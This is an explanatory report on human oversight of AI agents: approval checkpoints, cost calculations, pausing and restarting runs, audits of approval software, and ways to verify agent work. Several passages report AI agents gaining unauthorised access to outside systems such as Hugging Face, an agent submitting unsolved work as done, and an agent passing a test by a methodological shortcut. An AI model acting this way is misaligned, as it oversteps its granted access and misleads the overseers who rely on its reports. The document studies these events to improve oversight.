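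A runtime control determines whether each action may proceed, but *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that it does not show outsiders what the deployment as a whole may do, or how good the evidence for those limits is. The next phase of SAFR may provide some of this information. According to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, MAS plans a "know your agent" protocol that would show a bank whom an agent represents, what authority and mandate it has, and how reliable it is.

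### Approving plans, actions and batches

Once a company knows which steps need a person, it must also choose what that person reviews. The person can approve the agent's plan before it starts, approve each action, approve many actions together, or receive a notice afterwards.

| What the reviewer receives | What she can see | What she cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | The purpose, the intended steps and the tools | Exact amounts and recipients, and whatever the agent finds on the way |
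| A single action | The exact payment, message or command | How it combines with actions that she has not seen |
| A batch | Totals, duplicates and outliers | The details of items she does not open |
| A notice afterwards | What the agent did and its immediate result | Harm that has yet to surface |

Misunderstandings are easiest to correct when reviewing the plan, before the agent has done anything. But approving a plan should not count as approving every step in it. Suppose the payments agent plans to update 40 suppliers' details from their latest invoices, and one of the invoices is a forgery with a new bank account. The plan looks sensible, and the reviewer cannot know about the forgery. Changes to bank accounts should therefore still wait for a person's approval.

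Reviewing the payments as a batch would help in the earlier case of several suppliers' payments going to one new account, because a list sorted by account number would make the repeated account obvious. But one click could also accept the bad payments along with the good ones. The R-fx tool does not allow batch confirmation for destructive steps, which seems a sensible limit for any irreversible action.

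Notifying a person after an agent acts works only while someone can still undo the action. When the R-fx tool automatically blocks an internet address, it notifies the operator, who has 15 minutes to see the notice and veto the block.

The request itself also affects what the reviewer can see. AWS recommends that it include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of the run. The reasoning deserves the least weight because it can be incomplete. For payments, the invoice and the supplier's previous account number would be more useful.

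The company must also decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. AWS suggests passing it to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default. The safe default for a supplier payment is usually to wait until morning, but waiting may be the most dangerous choice when an agent is defending a server against an attack.

### When a checkpoint pays for itself

Checkpoints cost money, and a simple calculation can show whether one is worth having. Let p be the chance that a step is harmful, L the loss if it goes ahead, d the detection rate, which is the share of truly bad proposals that the reviewer rejects, and c the cost of review and delay. Without a checkpoint, the expected loss per step is p × L. The reviewer prevents a share d of it, so the checkpoint pays when

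p × d × L > c.

In the constructed example, suppose 0.5% of payments to a new or changed bank account are harmful and each harmful payment loses $20,000 on average. The expected loss is then $100 per payment. A check costs $12, which includes $10 for twelve minutes of a reviewer's time and $2 for the delay. A reviewer who catches 80% of harmful payments prevents an expected loss of $80 per check. One who catches only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that people caught in Anthropic's experiment, prevents $13.60, barely more than the check costs. Below a detection rate of 12%, the check would lose money.

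Reviewers also reject sound proposals. If f is the share of sound proposals that they reject and w the cost of each such mistake, the condition becomes

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × w.

Suppose reviewers reject 2% of sound payments, and each mistake costs $100 in late fees and phone calls. This adds an average of $1.99 to the cost of each check. A check by the careful reviewer is still worth $66.01 more than it costs, but one by the weak reviewer now loses 39 cents. The second condition also exposes a reviewer who achieves a high detection rate by rejecting nearly everything.

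Human review is harder to justify for routine payments to known accounts. If one in 5,000 is harmful and the average loss is $3,000, a reviewer who catches 80% of the harmful ones prevents an expected loss of 48 cents per payment. That pays for about 35 seconds of her time, and few people could catch 80% at that speed. Automatically comparing the invoice with the order might work better and cost less.

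Review can be expensive. Pan cites a finding by the consultancy McKinsey that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent, while model usage made up 20 to 25%. He adds that the figures will differ across workflows.

The formula treats each checkpoint separately, but all of them draw on the same reviewers' attention. Suppose the company makes 20 payments a day to new accounts, and many extra approval requests lower the detection rate for those payments from 80% to 50%. The company's expected losses then rise by $600 a day. An extra checkpoint is worth adding only if its benefit exceeds that increase plus its own cost.

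### Where the calculation fails

Expected value is a poor guide to losses that could bankrupt a company, because a company that fails in its first year can't benefit from a good average over many years. Suppose each payment has a one-in-a-million chance of emptying the company's main account of $10 million and bankrupting it. If a check detects 80% of such payments, checking each payment prevents an expected loss of only $8, less than the $12 the check costs. But at 400 payments a day and 250 working days a year, the agent makes 100,000 payments annually, so the chance of bankruptcy within a year is almost 10%. Checking every payment would cut that chance to about 2%.

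Having the bank limit each payment and the daily total is probably the cheaper remedy here, because it reduces the possible loss without relying on anyone's attention. Other irreversible harms, such as a death or the exposure of someone's medical history, have no agreed monetary value to use for L.

Often nobody knows p. A company can then use the formula to find how rare harm would have to be before the checkpoint costs more than it saves. For the payments to new accounts, with a careful reviewer, that threshold is about one in 1,300. If nobody has evidence that harm is rarer than that, the checkpoint should stay. Even a good estimate can become outdated when someone is trying to cheat. For example, a fraudster who learns that payments under $5,000 skip review could send an invoice for $4,900.

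The formula also counts only the errors that a reviewer catches, but some people have a claim to human judgement even if it catches none. Suppose a bank finds that its staff almost never overturn the agent's loan refusals. On cost alone, it might stop having staff review them, but an applicant may reasonably want someone to hear why her income fell last year. Pan accepts that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene, provided the bank can explain which risk the checkpoint controls. That condition seems too narrow, because the applicant's claim does not depend on any risk to the bank.

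### Can an agent earn its autonomy?

Many organisations will want to start with frequent approvals and reduce them as the agent proves reliable. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which came out of a May meeting on AI safety research and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, supports this approach. Its companion report on agents includes human oversight among its ten principles. The report says that people should make structured decisions at defined points, and that the amount of checking should depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Organisations can then relax the approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. The report's main reason is that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them.

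Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, took a similar view in November 2026. "Autonomy is earned, step by step, on the evidence of its record," he said, according to The Business Times' *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (2026). But he also said users should never give agents standing access to anything where they could do irreversible damage, which presumably applies even to an agent with a perfect record.

Simple statistics support this exception. If an agent has made n payments without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. At any higher rate, such a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. For the payments to new accounts, the company would need about 4,000 clean payments before it could conclude that a $12 check costs more than it saves. At 20 a day, that takes 200 working days. For the $10 million loss, it would need two million clean payments, or 20 years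 at 400 a day. The provider will have replaced the model many times by then, and one model's record is weak evidence about its successor.

Weak review can also make an agent's record look better than it is. A reviewer who detects 13.6% of bad payments stops about 14 of every 100. The other 86 count as successes unless a supplier or an auditor discovers them later. If the company then relaxed its approvals because of the agent's good record, it would be giving the agent more freedom because the reviewer had missed its errors. Only independently verified payments should count toward the record, and errors that reviewers caught must count against the agent even though they did no harm.

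Earned autonomy is therefore reasonable for frequent actions whose possible losses are limited, provided the company grants it separately for each type of action. After some months of verified results, the finance manager might let reviewers approve payments to known accounts in batches. Payments to new accounts would still need a phone call, because thousands of correct payments to old suppliers are little evidence that the agent can spot a forged invoice from a new supplier. The bank's limits would stay in place however well the agent had performed.

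## Letting a task run on, pausing it and stopping it

Batch approval and per-payment caps limit what an agent may do in one step. Someone still has to decide whether the whole run should continue, and the organisation has to choose what happens if that person doesn't decide.

### Two defaults

A task can run until someone stops it, or it can stop unless someone renews its permission. The two defaults differ only when the operator does nothing, which will happen often because operators sleep and have other work.

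A hypothetical agent merges duplicate customer records overnight, 600 an hour. The operator leaves at midnight and returns at eight. Just after she leaves, a file arrives in a new format, and the agent starts merging the records of different customers. If it runs until she returns, it makes 4,800 wrong merges. If her permission lasts one hour, it makes 600. But on every night without a fault, the one-hour limit loses seven hours of good work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a similar drawback when it asked users for permission before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default but says it meant users couldn't start a large task and walk away.

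A rough calculation shows how long a permission should last. Let v be the value of an hour's work, λ the chance per hour that the run goes wrong, and D the damage per hour from then on. If the agent runs unattended for T hours, the expected gain is about

v × T − λ × D × T² / 2.

The damage grows with the square of the time because a longer run gives a fault more time to begin and more time to continue. The gain is largest at T = v / (λ × D) and falls to zero at twice that length. Suppose an hour of merging is worth $30, a fault begins in one hour out of 200, and each wrong merge costs $2.50 to undo, so that D is $1,500. On average, the best permission then lasts four hours and gains $60 a night, while running for all eight hours gains nothing.

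A busy operator may not look at an agent all afternoon if it runs on by default. But if she has to renew it every ten minutes, she gets 48 requests in an eight-hour day and will probably start granting them unread. Her review is then nominal, and the company bears the same risk as if the agent ran on by default.

She can also misjudge a run. If she mistakenly thinks it is going well, a renewal request at least makes her look again. But when she is too suspicious, each request gives her another chance to halt sound work, and halting can itself do damage. An agent that stops while moving a company's files to a new server may leave them split between the old server and the new one.

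Letting a run continue by default suits work that someone is watching or can easily undo. Expiring permissions are better for unattended runs whose mistakes could affect outsiders. A company can also combine the two by letting runs continue unless an alert goes unresolved, as OpenAI does in its own research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

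The arrangement still depends on people responding when they are paged. It is also slow compared with how fast an agent works, because OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring flagging a concern. Even if everyone meets these targets, the activity could continue for an hour. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

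### When the operator has to decide again

A time limit is the simplest trigger for a new decision about whether to continue, but a run can go wrong long before its permission expires. The table lists six triggers for the hypothetical payments example.

| Trigger | Limit (constructed example) | What the operator must see |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Four hours since her last decision | Everything the agent has done since then, and what remains |
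| Spending | The day's total is 50% above the usual one | The running total and the largest payments in it |
| Change of scope | The agent starts editing suppliers' records | The original task next to the new step |
| Repeated failure | The same step fails three times | The error messages, and what the agent tried in between |
| Unexpected access | The agent tries to open an account that is not on its list | The attempt, as the system that refused it recorded it |
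| New information | The bank warns of forged invoices from one supplier | The warning and every pending payment it affects |

Repeated failure should be a separate trigger for pausing or stopping a task, because an agent that fails with one method may try another, as Brandwine's database agent did. Persistence helps with hard tasks, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that it also gives a long-running model more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

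The harness should apply the triggers because, like the approval rules, they have to work outside the agent. Agents' own questions are a useful addition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

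The operator also needs to know what she can no longer prevent. Mirsky and colleagues point out that people take time to respond and that actions may already be under way when they do. If the harness prompts her at 2:00 and she answers at 2:40, the screen should show the state of the payments at 2:40. It should also show what will happen if she does not answer, and let her pause the run, end it or continue it under narrower limits.

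### What experienced users do

Users of coding agents seem to move from the second default towards the first as they gain experience. Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions run with full auto-approval, in which the agent acts without asking. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

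Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Giving up step-by-step approval may lose little, since people caught so few dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, although Claude judged which sessions had succeeded.

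The other interpretation is that people supervise less. Users do not always interrupt an agent because they caught an error. They stopped it to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because it was slow, stuck or excessive in 17%, and because they already had enough help in 7%. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. On Anthropic's platform for developers, Claude detected some human involvement in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks but only 67% in complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, since Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none.

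Experienced users interrupt more often per turn than new users, but they may interrupt less often per action because their turns may be longer. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100. Novices' instructions typically led to about five actions and experts' to about 12. If new users resembled those novices and experienced users resembled the experts, new users would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users once per 133. This comparison is rough because the study rated people's expertise in the task, not their experience with the product.

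The same study offers some support for the first interpretation. People made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions, so many may be supervising the direction of the work and leaving the steps to the agent. The data show that experienced users check fewer individual actions in advance, but not whether they catch more or fewer serious mistakes, because neither study measured how many harmful actions each group of users missed.

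Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it is reasonable for reversible work. Software is unusually easy to supervise, as Anthropic acknowledges, because users can test and compare the results before releasing them. By contrast, interrupting a payments agent cannot stop money that has already left the bank.

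The February figures may already be dated. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so part of the rise came from people changing that setting. Auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action before it runs, is now the default, so new users probably start closer to the level that experienced users reached.

### Who may stop a task and who may restart it

Many people should be able to stop an agent, because any of them may be the one who notices a problem. If five people each independently have a 30% chance of noticing a fault, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Letting any of them restart the run is risky, though, because one person's mistake is enough to restart a faulty agent. If each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the fault is gone, the chance that at least one does is 41%.

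Stopping the agent also requires less evidence than restarting it. A suspicion is enough to stop it, since a mistaken stop usually causes only some delay. Whoever restarts the agent needs to know what went wrong and why it will not happen again. In the payments example, both reviewers, the operator and the head of IT security could therefore be allowed to stop the whole run, while the finance manager still decides whether to restart it, as in the table of roles.

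Sharing the power to stop a run can leave nobody watching it, as can naming a whole team in the table of roles. The operator should therefore keep the duty to watch, even if others are allowed to stop the run. Sharing the power can also lead to more mistaken stops. If five people each stop a sound run by mistake on one day in 100, the company loses about one day in 20. That would be a reason to train them better before taking away their power to stop runs.

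The finance manager may be under pressure to restart the agent, with suppliers calling about late payments. Before she does, she should have to write down the cause, the repair and the test that showed the repair works. If the cause was one of her own decisions, such as a payment limit she set too high, somebody else should decide whether to restart. The software should not restart the agent on its own either, because a schedule that launches the run at seven every morning could easily undo a stop from the evening before.

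### Stopping with payments half made

Closing the agent's window may not stop its payments, because the bank or another program may already have received the instructions. The operator should first cut off the agent's ability to submit new instructions, preferably at the gateway to the bank, where the agent cannot undo the block. Then she has to find out how far each payment has got.

Suppose, in the constructed example, she stops the run when the bank has confirmed 250 of the day's 400 payments. Another 80 are waiting for a reviewer and can stay where they are. Reviewers have accepted 40 more that the software has not sent yet. These should wait too, and somebody should review them again before the software sends them, because the reason for the stop may affect them.

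The remaining 30 are difficult because the software has sent them but the bank has not confirmed them. Sending them all again may pay some suppliers twice, while assuming that they all went through may leave others unpaid, so the operator has to ask the bank about each one. A unique reference on every payment helps if the bank refuses a second payment with the same reference.

The company's own books may also be incomplete. If the agent paid an invoice but stopped before marking it as paid, on its next run it will find the invoice still marked as unpaid and propose it again. The operator should compare the bank's list with the books before anyone restarts the agent. She should also check what people did by hand in the meantime, since a colleague may have paid an urgent invoice.

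If the bank has already paid a fraudster, stopping the agent will not bring the money back. Someone has to ask the bank to recall the payment, and the instructions for stopping the agent should include that person's name and the bank's emergency number.

### An audit of approvals and rejections

All of this assumes that the software carries out what people decide, which Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*. They required an approval system to ensure that rejected work does not happen and that approved work gets done if it is still possible and its conditions still hold. Testing only one requirement would reveal little, since an agent that does nothing would meet the first.

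Researchers gave each of three language models 100 cases from a simulated retailer. Each case ran twice from the same starting point, once with an approval and once with a rejection. The researchers checked the outcomes in the retailer's records and ignored the agent's own report. The agents took none of the 300 rejected actions, but they left seven of the 300 approved cases unfinished. In one, the agent cancelled an order, then asked again about a second cancellation the customer had already approved. In another, it found a price difference and asked for confirmation, as a careful employee might.

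The software around the models caused more trouble. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, kept approvals on record after a pause but dropped 336 of 672 approved actions because it did not put them back in its queue. All 672 rejections held. After the researchers repaired the scheduling, all 672 approved actions went through. In Google's framework, when one reply approved two parallel cancellations, only one was carried out, in all three tasks and with every model. Both went through when they were approved in separate replies.

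Two tests with simulated banking tools are relevant to the payments example. In one, a person approved a transfer on condition that a certain reserve remained in the account. Another payment then reduced the balance, but the software made the transfer anyway. In the other, the person withdrew one transfer and approved another, but the software still sent the first before processing the change. Each failure occurred in all four relevant runs with each model. These results give a payments company good reason to recheck old approvals after a pause.

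Deng and colleagues also selected 100 public workflows built with n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, and could fairly compare approval with rejection in 59 of them. Four of these 59 carried out the protected action after a person had clicked "Reject". One sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production, and one published a social media post, all without checking the person's answer. The fourth followed its path for rejections but recorded the status as "Approved". All four would have passed an inspection that only checked whether the workflow contained an approval step.

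The researchers say their tests do not estimate how common such failures are. They chose cases where they expected trouble and repeated many of them in different configurations, so CrewAI's 50% is not a failure rate for everyday use. The tests do show that these faults exist in software that anyone can use, and that a company can look for them with little effort. In a test copy of the payments system, the operator could approve one payment, reject another, withdraw a third and pause the run before a fourth, then check which ones reached the simulated bank.

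### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies faced the same decisions about their own models in 2026. In July, OpenAI paused internal access to a model for long-running tasks after the model failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had missed. That month, OpenAI's agents also gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused research use of its most advanced models wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It examined each workload separately before letting it resume.

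OpenAI (2026) reported that it had taken stricter measures with one internal prototype involved in the incident, deactivating and encrypting the model and restricting researchers' access to it. This is closer to ending a run than to pausing it, since nobody can casually switch the model back on. OpenAI later acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

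On 18 August the company announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a form of training that rewards a model for desired results. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the pause the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its development over safety. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold while staff gathered "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model behaves as intended. The company did not say in the announcement how much evidence would be enough.

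In September a research model again gained internet access without authorisation, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of the research environments, then fixed the weaknesses they found. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Trying to make the failure happen again is a much better test than waiting to see whether it recurs. But OpenAI itself designed the test, judged the result and permitted the restart.

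The public learned of the restart only on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. A day earlier, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had described other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

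Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic still maintained in mid-August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. That claim deserves some doubt, because Claude models have also reached the systems of outside organisations without authorisation. Axios added that both companies were slowing the release of some models or offering them to selected partners first, but neither was stopping.

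A company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors, which gives it a reason to restart early. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that the industry should start building tools to coordinate slowdowns across companies and countries.

### Outside evaluators and the decision to restart

In September, both companies also pledged to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is itself an evaluator and has since begun working with OpenAI.

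Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive such access and would publish its findings. Six METR employees now work at the company, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. They cannot see some material, such as customer data and model architecture. Anthropic may remove passages from their reports only if they fall into narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the company has removed too much.

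Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, is less independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promised them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and monitoring systems, and that METR will examine its largest reinforcement learning run. However, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo and choose which employees Apollo interviews. Transluce may use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI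 has approved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the arrangement falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

Clubic and ITPro report that these agreements let the evaluators investigate and publish, but neither mentions a power to halt a run or block a restart. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. A company could give the findings more influence by promising not to restart a halted run until an evaluator has published an opinion on whether the cause is gone.

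That promise would mean longer pauses, and evaluators would need enough time to form an opinion. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

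## Verifying results: who checks, and by what means

Anyone who has to accept an agent's work faces a smaller version of the problem the three investigators had at OpenAI. A thorough check can take as much effort as doing the work, and a quick one may establish very little.

### Six means of verification

The table lists the main ways to check a result, roughly from the cheapest and weakest to the most expensive and strongest.

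| Means | Typical cost | What it establishes | What it leaves to human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the agent's summary | Seconds or minutes | What the agent claims to have done | Whether it did so |
| Reading the work itself | Minutes to days | Whether the visible content is coherent and fits the request | Whether the facts are true, and what is missing |
| Checking the sources | Minutes per claim | Whether a source exists and supports the claim | Whether the source is right, and whether better ones exist |
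| Running tests written by someone else | Little to run, hours or days to write | Whether the work behaves correctly in the tested cases | Whether the tests cover what matters |
| Repeating the work | Up to the full cost of the original | Whether a separate attempt gives the same result | Whether both attempts share a mistake |
| Formal proof | Often days of specialist work | Whether an exact statement follows from exact assumptions | Whether the statement means what people think it means |

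In the constructed payments example, a reviewer could take a few seconds to read the agent's note that an invoice matches an order. She could also open both documents, phone the supplier, run a colleague's test for duplicate invoices, or recalculate the amount from the delivery notes. A formal proof could show that the payment software never exceeds its daily limit, but not that the supplier delivered any paper.

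It makes sense to start with the easiest checks, because if an invoice's lines don't add up, the checker can tell it is wrong without phoning anyone. But stopping there is a mistake when the loss could be large.

### Why the agent's own report is weak evidence

The same model usually produces both the work and the summary, so a misunderstanding tends to affect both. If the payments agent misreads a $1,900 invoice as $9,100, its summary will list the proposed $9,100 payment as matching the invoice.

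An agent can submit its work without having completed the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an evaluation of four models on 50 tasks, with 1,750 runs in all. One model submitted work in every trial, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

An agent's explanation of its own work can leave things out, and the full record may be too long to read. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh cite a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in total, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

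The summary is still useful as a list of claims to check. If it mentions 14 successful tests, the reviewer knows to look for the results of 14 tests in the system that ran them.

### Three studies of people checking an agent

Developers often try to help reviewers by making the agent's log easier to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well this works in Magentic-UI, a system whose agent browses the web while the user can watch, approve actions or take over. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were already familiar with such agents.

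In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Among the completed attempts, they and the agent got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items in the cart, although the browser showed two.

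The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a specification listing what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. They also took longest with the specification, almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. The study used different tasks for each design, which may explain some of the difference.

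People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but hides errors within them.

For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked the specification to the log, the screenshots and the websites. Twelve new participants judged four answers with it and four with a copy of the standard interface. Two answers in each set were wrong. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the standard one. Accuracy barely changed, at 77.1% (37 of 48 judgements) with the new interface and 72.9% (35 of 48) with the standard one. But when participants wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

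Calculations from the published averages also show that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, a detection rate of 54%. The new interface improved accuracy only on correct answers, two of which people had rejected with the old one. A company using the new interface to check supplier payments would have had fewer needless delays but just as many bad payments.

A likely reason is that the new interface repeated the agent's claims. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's log, so if the log wrongly showed a requirement as met, participants saw a green tick. On a payments screen, the tick beside "account number matches" should therefore be based on the supplier register and never on the agent's text.

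The studies were small, and the plausible range for the gain in speed includes no gain. Participants in the third study could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. Few people would go to that trouble at work for a low-stakes question, as several participants admitted.

### Correct results from the wrong method

Comparing an answer with a known correct one is a stronger check than reading a log, but it can still miss faulty work. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory whose staff write test tasks for coding agents. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the group.

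That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the numbers fell within the tolerance and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it examined how the agent had produced the numbers. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With different flies, the same shortcut could easily have given a wrong number. A second data set in which one fly behaved oddly might have exposed it without anyone having to read the code.

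Repeating the work can miss an error that both attempts share. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without an error, and the graph looks plausible. A second attempt that reused the same conversion would shift the labels in the same way, so the two results would agree.

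The lead researcher first checks a plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The plot is quick to read, but it could look normal even if every label were one frame off. To catch that error, somebody would have to compare a few labels with the video.

The fieldwork shows how such errors arise but not how often. They could also occur in other offices. If the payments agent copies last month's amount instead of reading the new invoice, every rent payment will be correct until the rent changes, and a reviewer who looks only at past results would consider the agent reliable.

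### Research without a known answer

Open-ended work has no known answer to check against, so the verdict depends heavily on who gives it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments. The original papers' authors, who were unusually well qualified to judge the results, then reviewed what the agents wrote.

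The agents did all the engineering without human help. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and supplied code that reproduced their results. The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with overall scores of two and one out of six. One agent tested a few signals from inside a model, found none useful, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

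Rerunning the code would have confirmed the numbers in that paper without exposing the bad inference. It took a reviewer who had worked on the same question for months to see how little the experiments supported the conclusion. The reviewer had also tried another way to answer the question, which helped.

The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew an AI system had written both, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible bias. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, showed many of the same failures.

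Ordinary peer review would have been a weaker check. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A company that receives a market analysis from an agent should likewise choose a reviewer who has studied that market, even if someone more senior is available.

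### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematicians can have a computer check every step of a proof. They write the statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the software rejects the proof if any step does not follow. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results with complete proofs of this kind. Quartz (2026) reports that they contained no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in Lean.

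The company's next large release was less complete, as only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). Published on 6 October, it contained 722 manuscripts, arranged in 372 families of related results, from a model that is not yet public. The manuscripts came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

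A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The company also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its internal audit found the problems, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

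At the end of November, Infobae still reported three withdrawn manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that Lean has not checked.

For the others, Lean determines whether the formal statement follows from its definitions and assumptions, but not whether it matches what the mathematician meant. For example, the statement "every even prime number greater than two is divisible by seven" is true because no such number exists, and Lean would accept a proof of it. The formal version of a famous problem can become just as empty if someone adds an assumption that nothing satisfies or translates a definition badly. The public leaderboard run by Lean separates the two checks. New problems go through careful review before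 they join the benchmark, and software verifies the solutions.

A correct proof may also prove something already known. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The person who runs the website that lists them replied that "open" there meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. Someone has to search the literature to find out whether a result is new.

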